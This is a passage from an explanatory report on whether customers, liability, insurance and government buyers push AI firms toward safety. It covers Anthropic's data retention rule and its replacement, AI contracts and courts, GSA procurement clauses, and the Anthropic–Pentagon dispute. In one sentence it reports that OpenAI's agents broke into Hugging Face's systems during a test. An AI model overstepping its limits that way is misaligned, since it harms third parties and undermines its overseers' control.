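However, the law did not always require immediate deletion. For US health records, Anthropic's *API and data retention* also listed terms that relied on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead. Some firms that said they could not accept the 30-day rule may have meant that they could not do so without months of legal work, which was still a good reason to choose another model in the meantime.

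It is hard to tell how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule. Fable 5 accounted for only 8% of spending on Anthropic's models in July, compared with 28% for the older Opus 4.8, according to billing data from the payments company Ramp published by Willison (2026). He attributes this to Fable 5's high price. The US government order that forced Anthropic to switch the model off from 12 June to 1 July (Lutkus, 2026) may also have put buyers off.

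### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's new design

In the August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would "be unpopular with customers" and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It also called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. By then it had made one concession, exempting its newest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

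Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI reaffirmed zero data retention for eligible business customers on 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It acknowledged that its safety systems for these customers examined each interaction separately, the same weakness Anthropic had identified. To address this, it developed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI was testing the system with a few customers and planned to start a wider rollout in September. The technical details were not yet public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

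Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was building something similar, so it had started before OpenAI made its offer public. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose membership includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had worked on the design with Anthropic for months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. OpenAI's offer may have hurried Anthropic's announcement, but customers' objections better explain the design.

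Anthropic announced the new system on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It said it had worked with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the 100 largest US companies. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention. In its launch post, *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company presented the change as a response to customer feedback, alongside a lower price.

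Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement only for eligible customers, though CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* treated the announcement as a retreat. In October, the June rule still applied to zero-retention customers unless Anthropic had told them they were eligible for an exemption. For eligible customers, the rule had lasted 12 weeks, and Fable 5 had been offline for nearly three of them.

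Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that an early version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards came out on 23 November. Customers who use it must still keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, but in their own cloud accounts.

### Who holds the data and who reviews it

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
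|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores prompts and answers | Anthropic, or in some cases the customer's cloud provider | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the encryption keys | Eligible customers could choose to manage their own | The customer | The customer |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | The customer, with details; Anthropic, without the conversations | The customer, in full; OpenAI, only the type and severity |
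| Who reviews flagged material | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's own staff | The customer's own staff |

Encryption makes stored data unreadable to anyone without the key. Under Anthropic's new system, the cloud provider runs software supplied by Anthropic that periodically scans the stored conversations for signs of serious misuse. If the software finds any, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data.

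These arrangements restrict people more than they restrict software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a program cannot scan a conversation without reading it, wherever the conversation is stored. Customers still have to trust that the program reports only what the provider has promised, and their security teams must now investigate the alerts. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

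OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. This would protect confidentiality more than either storage scheme.

### Did customers weaken the safeguard?

There is a case that the objections weakened safety. Anthropic called data retention essential in August, but less than three weeks later it let eligible customers use the same class of models without it. An early version of the new system came out almost 12 weeks after that. The exemption also covered Fable 5.1, a more capable model. In Anthropic's tests, the version of Fable 5.1 without cybersecurity safeguards had the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released.

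The gap was limited, though. Anthropic continued to store conversations from consumers and businesses that did not have zero retention, and Fable's safeguards still blocked individual dangerous requests. Customers also had to pass a check to get the exemption, so an anonymous criminal could not just sign up for it. The bigger danger was that someone would steal an exempt customer's credentials, the kind of attack Anthropic says is hard to detect without stored data.

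The permanent design also prevents Anthropic's reviewers from reading a flagged conversation to decide whether it is a real attack. In past cases, Anthropic used what it learned from an attack to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. With the new system, it will often need the customer's help to do either. A customer whose key was stolen has good reason to cooperate, but one whose employee used Claude to attack another company may prefer to deal with the matter quietly.

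On the other hand, the objections arguably led to a better safeguard. The new system keeps the 30-day record and the automated search for patterns, but removes regulated firms' main reason for refusing the June rule. Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer at Wells Fargo, said in Anthropic's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Wells Fargo is not a neutral judge, since it helped design the system and Anthropic chose to quote it, but it did get both of the things it wanted.

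A safety rule works only at companies that accept it, so a stricter rule can catch less misuse overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies insist on confidentiality and each has one serious attempt at misuse. If 40 companies accept a strict rule that catches 90% of attempts, it catches 36. If 90 accept a gentler system that catches 70%, it catches 63. The strict rule could still be safer if the companies that refused it used much weaker models, because misuse of those models would do less damage, but it would be less safe if they moved to an equally capable rival that checked each request separately.

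Competition may also have improved safety at OpenAI. If Private Safety Processing works as described, it will monitor zero-retention customers' use across conversations, which OpenAI did not do before. Anthropic had warned that competitors might not follow its lead. OpenAI did not follow it on retention, but did follow it in trying to detect misuse that spans many requests.

Customers probably made Anthropic's protection weaker for a few months, but the design they helped produce looks like a reasonable trade-off. Their main demand was confidentiality, not more protection for outsiders. The monitoring was Anthropic's idea, and the new system protects outsiders mostly because Anthropic insisted on keeping some form of detection while it changed the rest.

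### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from independent testers running the same simulated attacks against the June system and the new one, then counting how many each detected and how long it took. They would also need to include harmless activity, because security teams will ignore a system that produces too many false alarms. Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic has not argued that 30 days is the right retention period, so the test could include shorter and longer periods.

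Detection helps only if somebody acts on it. Anthropic could publish how many alerts customers confirm as real, how quickly they stop the activity and what happens when they do not respond. If customers usually act within hours, leaving the review to them does little harm. Frequent delays would support the view that customers had weakened the safeguard, especially if Anthropic rarely stepped in.

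Anthropic could also report how many customers have moved from the temporary exemption to the new system. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* makes access subject to an eligibility check and does not guarantee it. The exemption would have been a brief risk during a change of systems if it ended within a few months, but it would amount to abandoning the safeguard if large customers could keep it indefinitely.

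Past misuse reports are weak evidence of whether retaining conversations deters attackers. In Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was an attempt to copy the model's abilities. Retention may have deterred attackers, but those models were also new, expensive and protected by other safeguards, which could also explain the low number. The effect of the autumn exemption will be even harder to assess, because Anthropic kept no conversations from exempt customers to search later. If someone misused one of their accounts in those months, the first evidence may come from a victim.

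## Do liability and insurance make AI firms more careful?

A victim who can trace a loss to an AI system may be able to make someone pay for it. That threat gives firms a reason to take care even when their customers don't ask them to. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed an agent and the user who gave it a task may all share responsibility. The effect on a model provider depends on how much of the loss it has to pay.

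Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' suppliers. The agent accepts a forged change of bank details and sends $10 million of a manufacturer's money to thieves, who disappear with it. The firm built the agent on a provider's model, for which it pays $500,000 a year.

The manufacturer cannot sue the agent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that the law treats an AI system as property, which has no duties and cannot be a defendant. They worry that everyone involved can then blame the system's independence and say they did not foresee what it would do.

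The manufacturer can most easily sue the bookkeeping firm, because the two have a contract. It could also sue the provider, but would probably have to prove negligence. The liability limits in the provider's terms would not normally bind the manufacturer, because it never agreed to them. However, US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the two sides have no contract. The provider is therefore more likely to face a claim from the bookkeeping firm, under their contract.

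### What the contracts shift

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business customers' use of its API. They limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and lost data, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes the same 12-month limit at OpenAI, where each side also gives up claims for indirect losses. A March 2025 survey, cited by State of AI, found that 88% of AI vendors capped their liability. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

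Under a cap of $500,000, the provider would pay at most 5% of the $10 million loss. To get even that, the bookkeeping firm would have to show that the provider had broken the contract, which is hard if the provider supplied the model "as is". *The Warranty Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) says that a company that offers such a model to its own customers has accepted "all the liability with none of the control".

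The table shows who would bear the loss, in millions of dollars, if the manufacturer won its full claim against the bookkeeping firm.

| Situation | Provider | Bookkeeping firm | Firm's insurer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider did not break the contract | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The provider broke the contract | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The provider broke it, and a $5 million policy covers the loss | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 |
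| The provider broke it, but the firm has only $3 million and no insurance | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 6.5 |

The cap matters more when many customers face the same risk. If 100 such firms each had a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million, their combined expected losses would be $10 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would save them $5 million but save the provider only $250,000 in damages. If the measure cost $1 million, the provider would need another reason to adopt it. Customers could give it one by paying more for a safer AI model, as they do in Tsoy's model, but only if they could tell that it was safer.

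Both providers accept more responsibility for copyright. In its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, OpenAI promises to cover third-party claims against API customers that the model's output infringes intellectual property. Anthropic made a similar promise at the end of 2023, after Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Both promises have exceptions, such as for customers who should have known that the output infringed, or who broke the provider's rules. But neither company's cap applies to its indemnities, so a provider might pay all of a $10 million copyright claim but only 5% of a $10 million payment error.

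This gives providers a strong reason to be careful about copyright. It also suggests that competition for business customers can change who bears a loss. Contracts for AI agents may be starting to change in a similar way. A law firm's analysis from February 2026, cited by tianpan.co, found that these contracts were using terms from outsourcing agreements, including broader indemnities.

OpenAI's cap also has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, according to ConductAtlas. A very careless provider could therefore owe the full $10 million, but the customer would have to prove the carelessness in arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so other buyers might never learn what went wrong.

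### Whom the courts hold responsible

Many early cases have been against the company that dealt with the victim. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the United States, patients have sued health insurers, claiming that AI systems wrongly denied care their doctors had recommended. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, rather than its supplier, over facial recognition that produced thousands of false matches, according to Seampoint's *The AI Liability Squeeze*.

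Cases like these give business buyers good reason to fear an AI system's mistakes, which supports the second link in the argument, but they put no direct pressure on the provider.

A case against Workday, which sells hiring software, could change that. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, claims that its screening tools discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that had delegated part of their hiring to it. Seampoint reads the case as holding the supplier liable for the software's errors, but the ruling did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

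Makers of consumer chatbots also face claims directly. A US court allowed a product-liability claim against Character.AI to go forward, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The plaintiff was the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after talking with one of the company's chatbots. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankrupt companies often cannot pay damages in full, so the threat of a lawsuit has less effect on a firm already short of money.

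Someone who sues a provider for negligence must show that it was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the model. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that this is difficult while standards of reasonable care are still emerging. He also thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University said courts don't always need to know how a system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that somebody was at fault.

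### What the EU's new directive covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a model provider could face a claim when its model is part of another company's product. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

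Only individuals can claim under the directive, not businesses, so the manufacturer in the example could claim nothing for its $10 million. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. They also cannot claim for purely financial loss, such as savings that an agent sent to a thief. If a defective agent ran a home's heating system and injured someone, the injured person could claim.

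The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for businesses as well as individuals to prove that an AI system caused their loss. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among member states, according to AI Standard of Care. In Europe, businesses therefore still rely mainly on contracts and national law.

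### The debate over strict liability

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if nobody can prove it was at fault. The usual example is a tiger's owner, who must pay if the tiger bites a neighbour, however strong the cage was. The idea gained support in the United States after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

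Supporters of strict liability argue that some AI risks remain even when a developer takes every reasonable precaution. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where some debris may always land in the wrong place. He adds that strict liability would spare judges and juries from deciding what counts as reasonable care in cutting-edge research. The DT Next editorial *Product liability* credits lawsuits with forcing makers of cars, aeroplanes and tobacco to make their products safer or restrict access to them. It also cites law professor Bryan Choi, who notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation.

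The most detailed proposal is a model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It covers only the most powerful models, and only harm above a high threshold:

- at least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries,
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The bill would exempt downstream firms and void contracts that force them to cover a developer's liability. The institute says these firms can do little to test or repair the underlying model. The $10 million payment error would fall far below the threshold, so the bill would not help the manufacturer.

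Critics doubt that strict liability would work as intended. Kahn warns that it could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A provider that had to pay for every misuse of its model might prefer to sell finished services it controls. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a sceptical essay, adds that some supporters of wider software liability are trial lawyers, who would gain business from it. Calo expects courts to reject strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful, so imposing it would probably require new legislation.

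Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, answers the objection about open source by arguing that giving something away has never excused carelessness, since courts long ago stopped exempting charities from liability. Choi defends a duty to take care, which is weaker than strict liability. The institute's bill would hold developers strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after they release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model.

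Liability in general has wider support than strict liability. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the White House adviser David Sacks and the former regulator Lina Khan have all said that AI firms should be legally responsible for their systems, according to the Toyo Keizai report *深刻さを増すハッキング…AIの暴走で急浮上するオープンAIやアンソロピックの"法的責任"*.

Bills in Congress differ on whether victims must prove fault. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, includes strict liability and would bar developers from using their terms to limit liability unreasonably. Under the Act, downstream firms could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent (Mondaq, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat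 rolls out AI liability proposal*).

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would require proof of fault. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would punish developers who failed to build reasonable safeguards when they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack. Murphy said executives could go to prison. The threat of prison could deter them even when the damage exceeded what their company could pay.

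### What insurers have done

The bookkeeping firm might have insurance against the $10 million loss. Many older policies cover AI losses without mentioning AI, but insurers have begun to exclude them. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies with state regulators by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not put it into every policy, and Bloomberg Law says insurers have made limited use of the exclusions so far.

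General liability policies mostly cover injuries and damaged property, so the bookkeeping firm would look first to its professional liability policy. Bloomberg Law warns that insurers may also use older exclusions in that type of policy, such as those for security incidents. Coverage can depend on an exclusion's wording, since one for any claim "arising out of" AI output might apply to the bad payment even though a forger caused it.

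Insurers also sell policies written for AI. According to tianpan.co, Armilla, a specialist backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, launched one in 2025 that requires ongoing checks of the model's quality, and Testudo followed in January 2026. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, ties its insurance to its own tests. These policies have short track records and can leave gaps in cover. Some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, so a firm that switched to a newer model might lose its cover. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most large language models.

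Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* recalls that insurers first covered cyberattacks under policies that didn't mention them, then excluded them, and later sold separate policies. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many insurers began to demand multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Insurers did make companies more careful in this case, but only after years of expensive claims.

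### When insurance rewards care

Insurance encourages care when the insurer can see a firm's precautions and lower the premium for them. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has a 2% chance each year of a $10 million loss, and that having a person approve large payments would cut the chance to 1%. The expected annual loss would fall from $200,000 to $100,000. If the insurer charged 30% more than the expected loss, the premium would fall from $260,000 to $130,000, and the firm would save money if the approvals cost less than $130,000 a year.

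If the insurer charged the same whether or not a firm paid for approvals, a fully insured firm would have little reason to pay for them, and insurance could make it less careful. Insurers limit this problem by making the insured firm pay the first part of any loss.

Insurers could also put pressure on model providers. An insurer with thousands of customers could learn which models cause the most claims, something no single buyer can see, and charge less to firms that use the safer ones. It could not easily recover past losses from the provider, because an insurer that sues on a customer's behalf normally faces the same liability cap as the customer.

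Insurance works best for losses that are common and unrelated to one another. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms that each have an independent 1% chance of losing $10 million in a given year, it can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the 1% chance is of a fault that hits them all together, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion at once. The average yearly cost is $100 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second.

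New risks are hard to price because insurers set premiums from past claims. There are few claims for AI agents, and the models change quickly. An insurer that cannot estimate the risk may refuse to cover it or charge careful and careless firms the same high price. Insurers also struggle to give discounts for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened, because no claims record shows which precautions work.

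### How the providers insure themselves

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its insurance may not cover all its liability for misuse of its models or for the models' own behaviour. It warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. This warning is more credible than most in a prospectus because insurers are reluctant to provide cover.

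OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits that could cost billions. Anthropic was already using its own money to help pay for a $1.5 billion settlement.

A provider that pays its own claims has more reason to prevent them than a fully insured one. But it has no insurer to inspect its work or raise its premium when its safeguards weaken.

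Askell and colleagues pointed out that a company cannot lose more than it has. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, enough to pay for a $20 billion disaster but only 13% of a $1 trillion one. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, argues that insurance and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. For catastrophes, it calls instead for licences, independent tests before release and a legal power to stop dangerous work.

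## Do government buyers reward careful behaviour?

A government agency acts for the public, so in principle it should care more than a private company about harm to people outside the contract. For example, an insurer has little reason to look for valid claims that its AI agent wrongly rejects, but an agency that decides disability claims should look for those mistakes because it serves the claimants. But governments also have other aims, such as winning wars, and powers that private customers lack.

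### What US agencies ask of suppliers

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. It is strictest about "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For example, before an agency uses AI to help decide disability claims, it must test the system and assess its likely impact. Afterwards it must monitor the system, keep trained people in charge and give claimants a way to appeal. A supplier with good test results makes these requirements easier to meet, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

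M-25-22, the memorandum on purchasing, directs agencies to protect their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and favour American AI. Suppliers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems.

A third memorandum followed in December 2025. In July, the President had ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which require truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the December guidance added transparency and documentation requirements for suppliers.

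The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then turned these policies into a contract clause. It published a draft in March 2026, a revision in June and a final version on 28 September, which took effect on 19 October. The table groups the main requirements by what a supplier must do.

| Kind of requirement | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
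| Testing and documentation | Hand over existing documents on tests and known flaws; let the government run its own tests; report weaker safeguards within 7 days | Let the government run its own tests; report materially weaker safeguards within 7 days; summarise the steps an agent records |
| Security | Keep government data separate; don't train on it; report incidents within 72 hours; use only American AI | Keep government data separate; don't train on it unless the contract allows it; report incidents within 72 hours; use American AI as far as possible |
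| Supplier's own restrictions | Allow any lawful government use; don't refuse requests because of company policy | The clause overrides conflicting company terms |

The government's right to run its own tests probably gives suppliers the strongest reason to be careful. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the government keep its test questions and methods secret, so a supplier could not train a model just to pass. It also asked suppliers to try to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one. The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

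The financial penalty is modest. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, the supplier may have to pay up to 25% of the order's value toward removing the system. The clause also sets a minimum standard, so a supplier that tests more than the agency requires has no right to a higher price.

Most of the security requirements protect the government's own data, but their limits on reading and keeping that data could make misuse harder to detect. The March draft allowed a supplier's staff to read government data only when necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and it barred suppliers from keeping data longer than the contract allowed. Banks and law firms similarly objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule.

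The draft's most contentious terms for safety concerned suppliers' own restrictions. They would have given the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The draft would also have required suppliers to warn the government if their safeguards got weaker. It therefore treated safeguards as useful for limiting errors, but as a defect if they stopped officials from doing something lawful. Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, so the models could apparently have kept refusals learned in training.

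Advocacy groups and industry both objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" about the draft in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), and singled out the licence, which the government could not lose during the contract. In June GSA replaced it with a licence limited to the purposes of each contract. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the final clause still prevails over a supplier's commercial terms where the two conflict.

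GSA also cut most of the language on ideology. The final clause calls for suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but still lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. If suppliers don't know what officials are testing for, they may spend money on pleasing them instead of on accuracy.

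Many agencies buy AI from a contractor that builds on another company's model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the contractor remains responsible even when it does not control the model. The contractor must pass some duties on to subcontractors that handle government data, which can include the model provider. This reduces the risk, described by Laufer and colleagues, that a rule binding only the specialist firm lets the provider do less on safety. But the duties mostly concern government data, so they give the provider less reason to work on harms unrelated to data.

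None of these rules does much to address severe risks. The March draft let the government test for "safety" without defining the term, and did not require suppliers to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### How the EU's model contract differs

The European Union offers public buyers voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which a network of buyers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives benefits. It requires the supplier to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, document and log how the system works, and make human oversight possible.

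These clauses reward testing and documentation more directly than GSA's do, because the supplier must continually find and reduce risks instead of only showing the buyer what it already has. They also tie the supplier's duties to an intended purpose described in the contract, so the supplier can test for that purpose, which it could not do for "any lawful" one. However, the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the clauses give little idea of how a European defence ministry would respond to a supplier that refused certain uses.

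### Why Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

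Amodei gave his reasons in a public statement in February 2026. He argued that AI could combine scattered, harmless-looking records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this. He also said that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. The second reason fits the commercial argument, since a supplier was telling a customer that its product could not yet do a dangerous job reliably.

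The department's spokesman said that it had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. The department objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. There is a serious case for this view, because elected officials, unlike a supplier's executives, answer to voters. A commander also needs to know before an operation starts whether a tool will refuse an order, so in that sense the department was asking for reliability too.

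On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and he and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans to remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Defense Department's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work. GSA released its draft clause on 6 March, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), a summary by the law firm Burr & Forman, presented the dispute as part of the draft's background.

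A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, as the department did. On the night of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department with models for classified work. OpenAI said the deal respected limits much like Anthropic's, but the company accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied partly on existing law and its own technical safeguards to enforce those limits. If OpenAI's account is right, the department may have objected less to the limits than to letting a supplier make the final decision about them.

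### What the courts decided

The designation went much further than ending a contract. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws.

The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. In August a federal court in California ruled that openly enforcing contract terms was not sabotage and set that designation aside. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

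The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. It also found that the failed contract talks, not the company's public statements, had led to the designation.

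By then, the government had dropped a claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after the military installed it. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

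Every leading provider trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could in principle apply to all of them. The defence secretary must still find that removal is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the ruling leaves much to the secretary's judgement. A provider that wants to avoid trouble therefore has to guess which refusals a future secretary will dislike.

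On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They said the department announced its "conclusion first and justification later" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also argued that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation.

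The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A think tank aligned with Trump also backed the department, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If courts accept that kind of evidence, companies will have a reason to say less about the dangers of their products.

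The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the second designation stands, despite Anthropic's victory in California. It covers the Defense Department's systems and its contractors' work for the department. The appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

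### The export restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic's next conflict with the government involved the government's powers as a regulator. The June order was an export restriction that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. An American company that used Fable 5 might have had foreign staff in any of its offices, and Anthropic could not separate users by nationality in time, so it had to switch off both models for every customer. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks.

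The restrictions did not reward Anthropic for building extra safeguards into Fable 5, since customers lost it along with the less restricted Mythos 5. The restrictions may still have reduced the risk of misuse for those weeks. But a provider deciding how much to spend on safeguards would have learned that safeguards did not guarantee it could keep selling a model. The government had called Anthropic a risk in March and restricted its best models in June, but the Pentagon remained interested in a Claude Mythos model because of its skill in cybersecurity, the former officials noted.

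### Grok and the officials who objected to it

The government's purchases from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, are a contrasting case. On 8 July 2025 Grok published antisemitic posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Six days later the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September GSA agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies at 42 cents per agency for 18 months. More than 30 advocacy groups had asked OMB to keep Grok out of government, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned the military contract.

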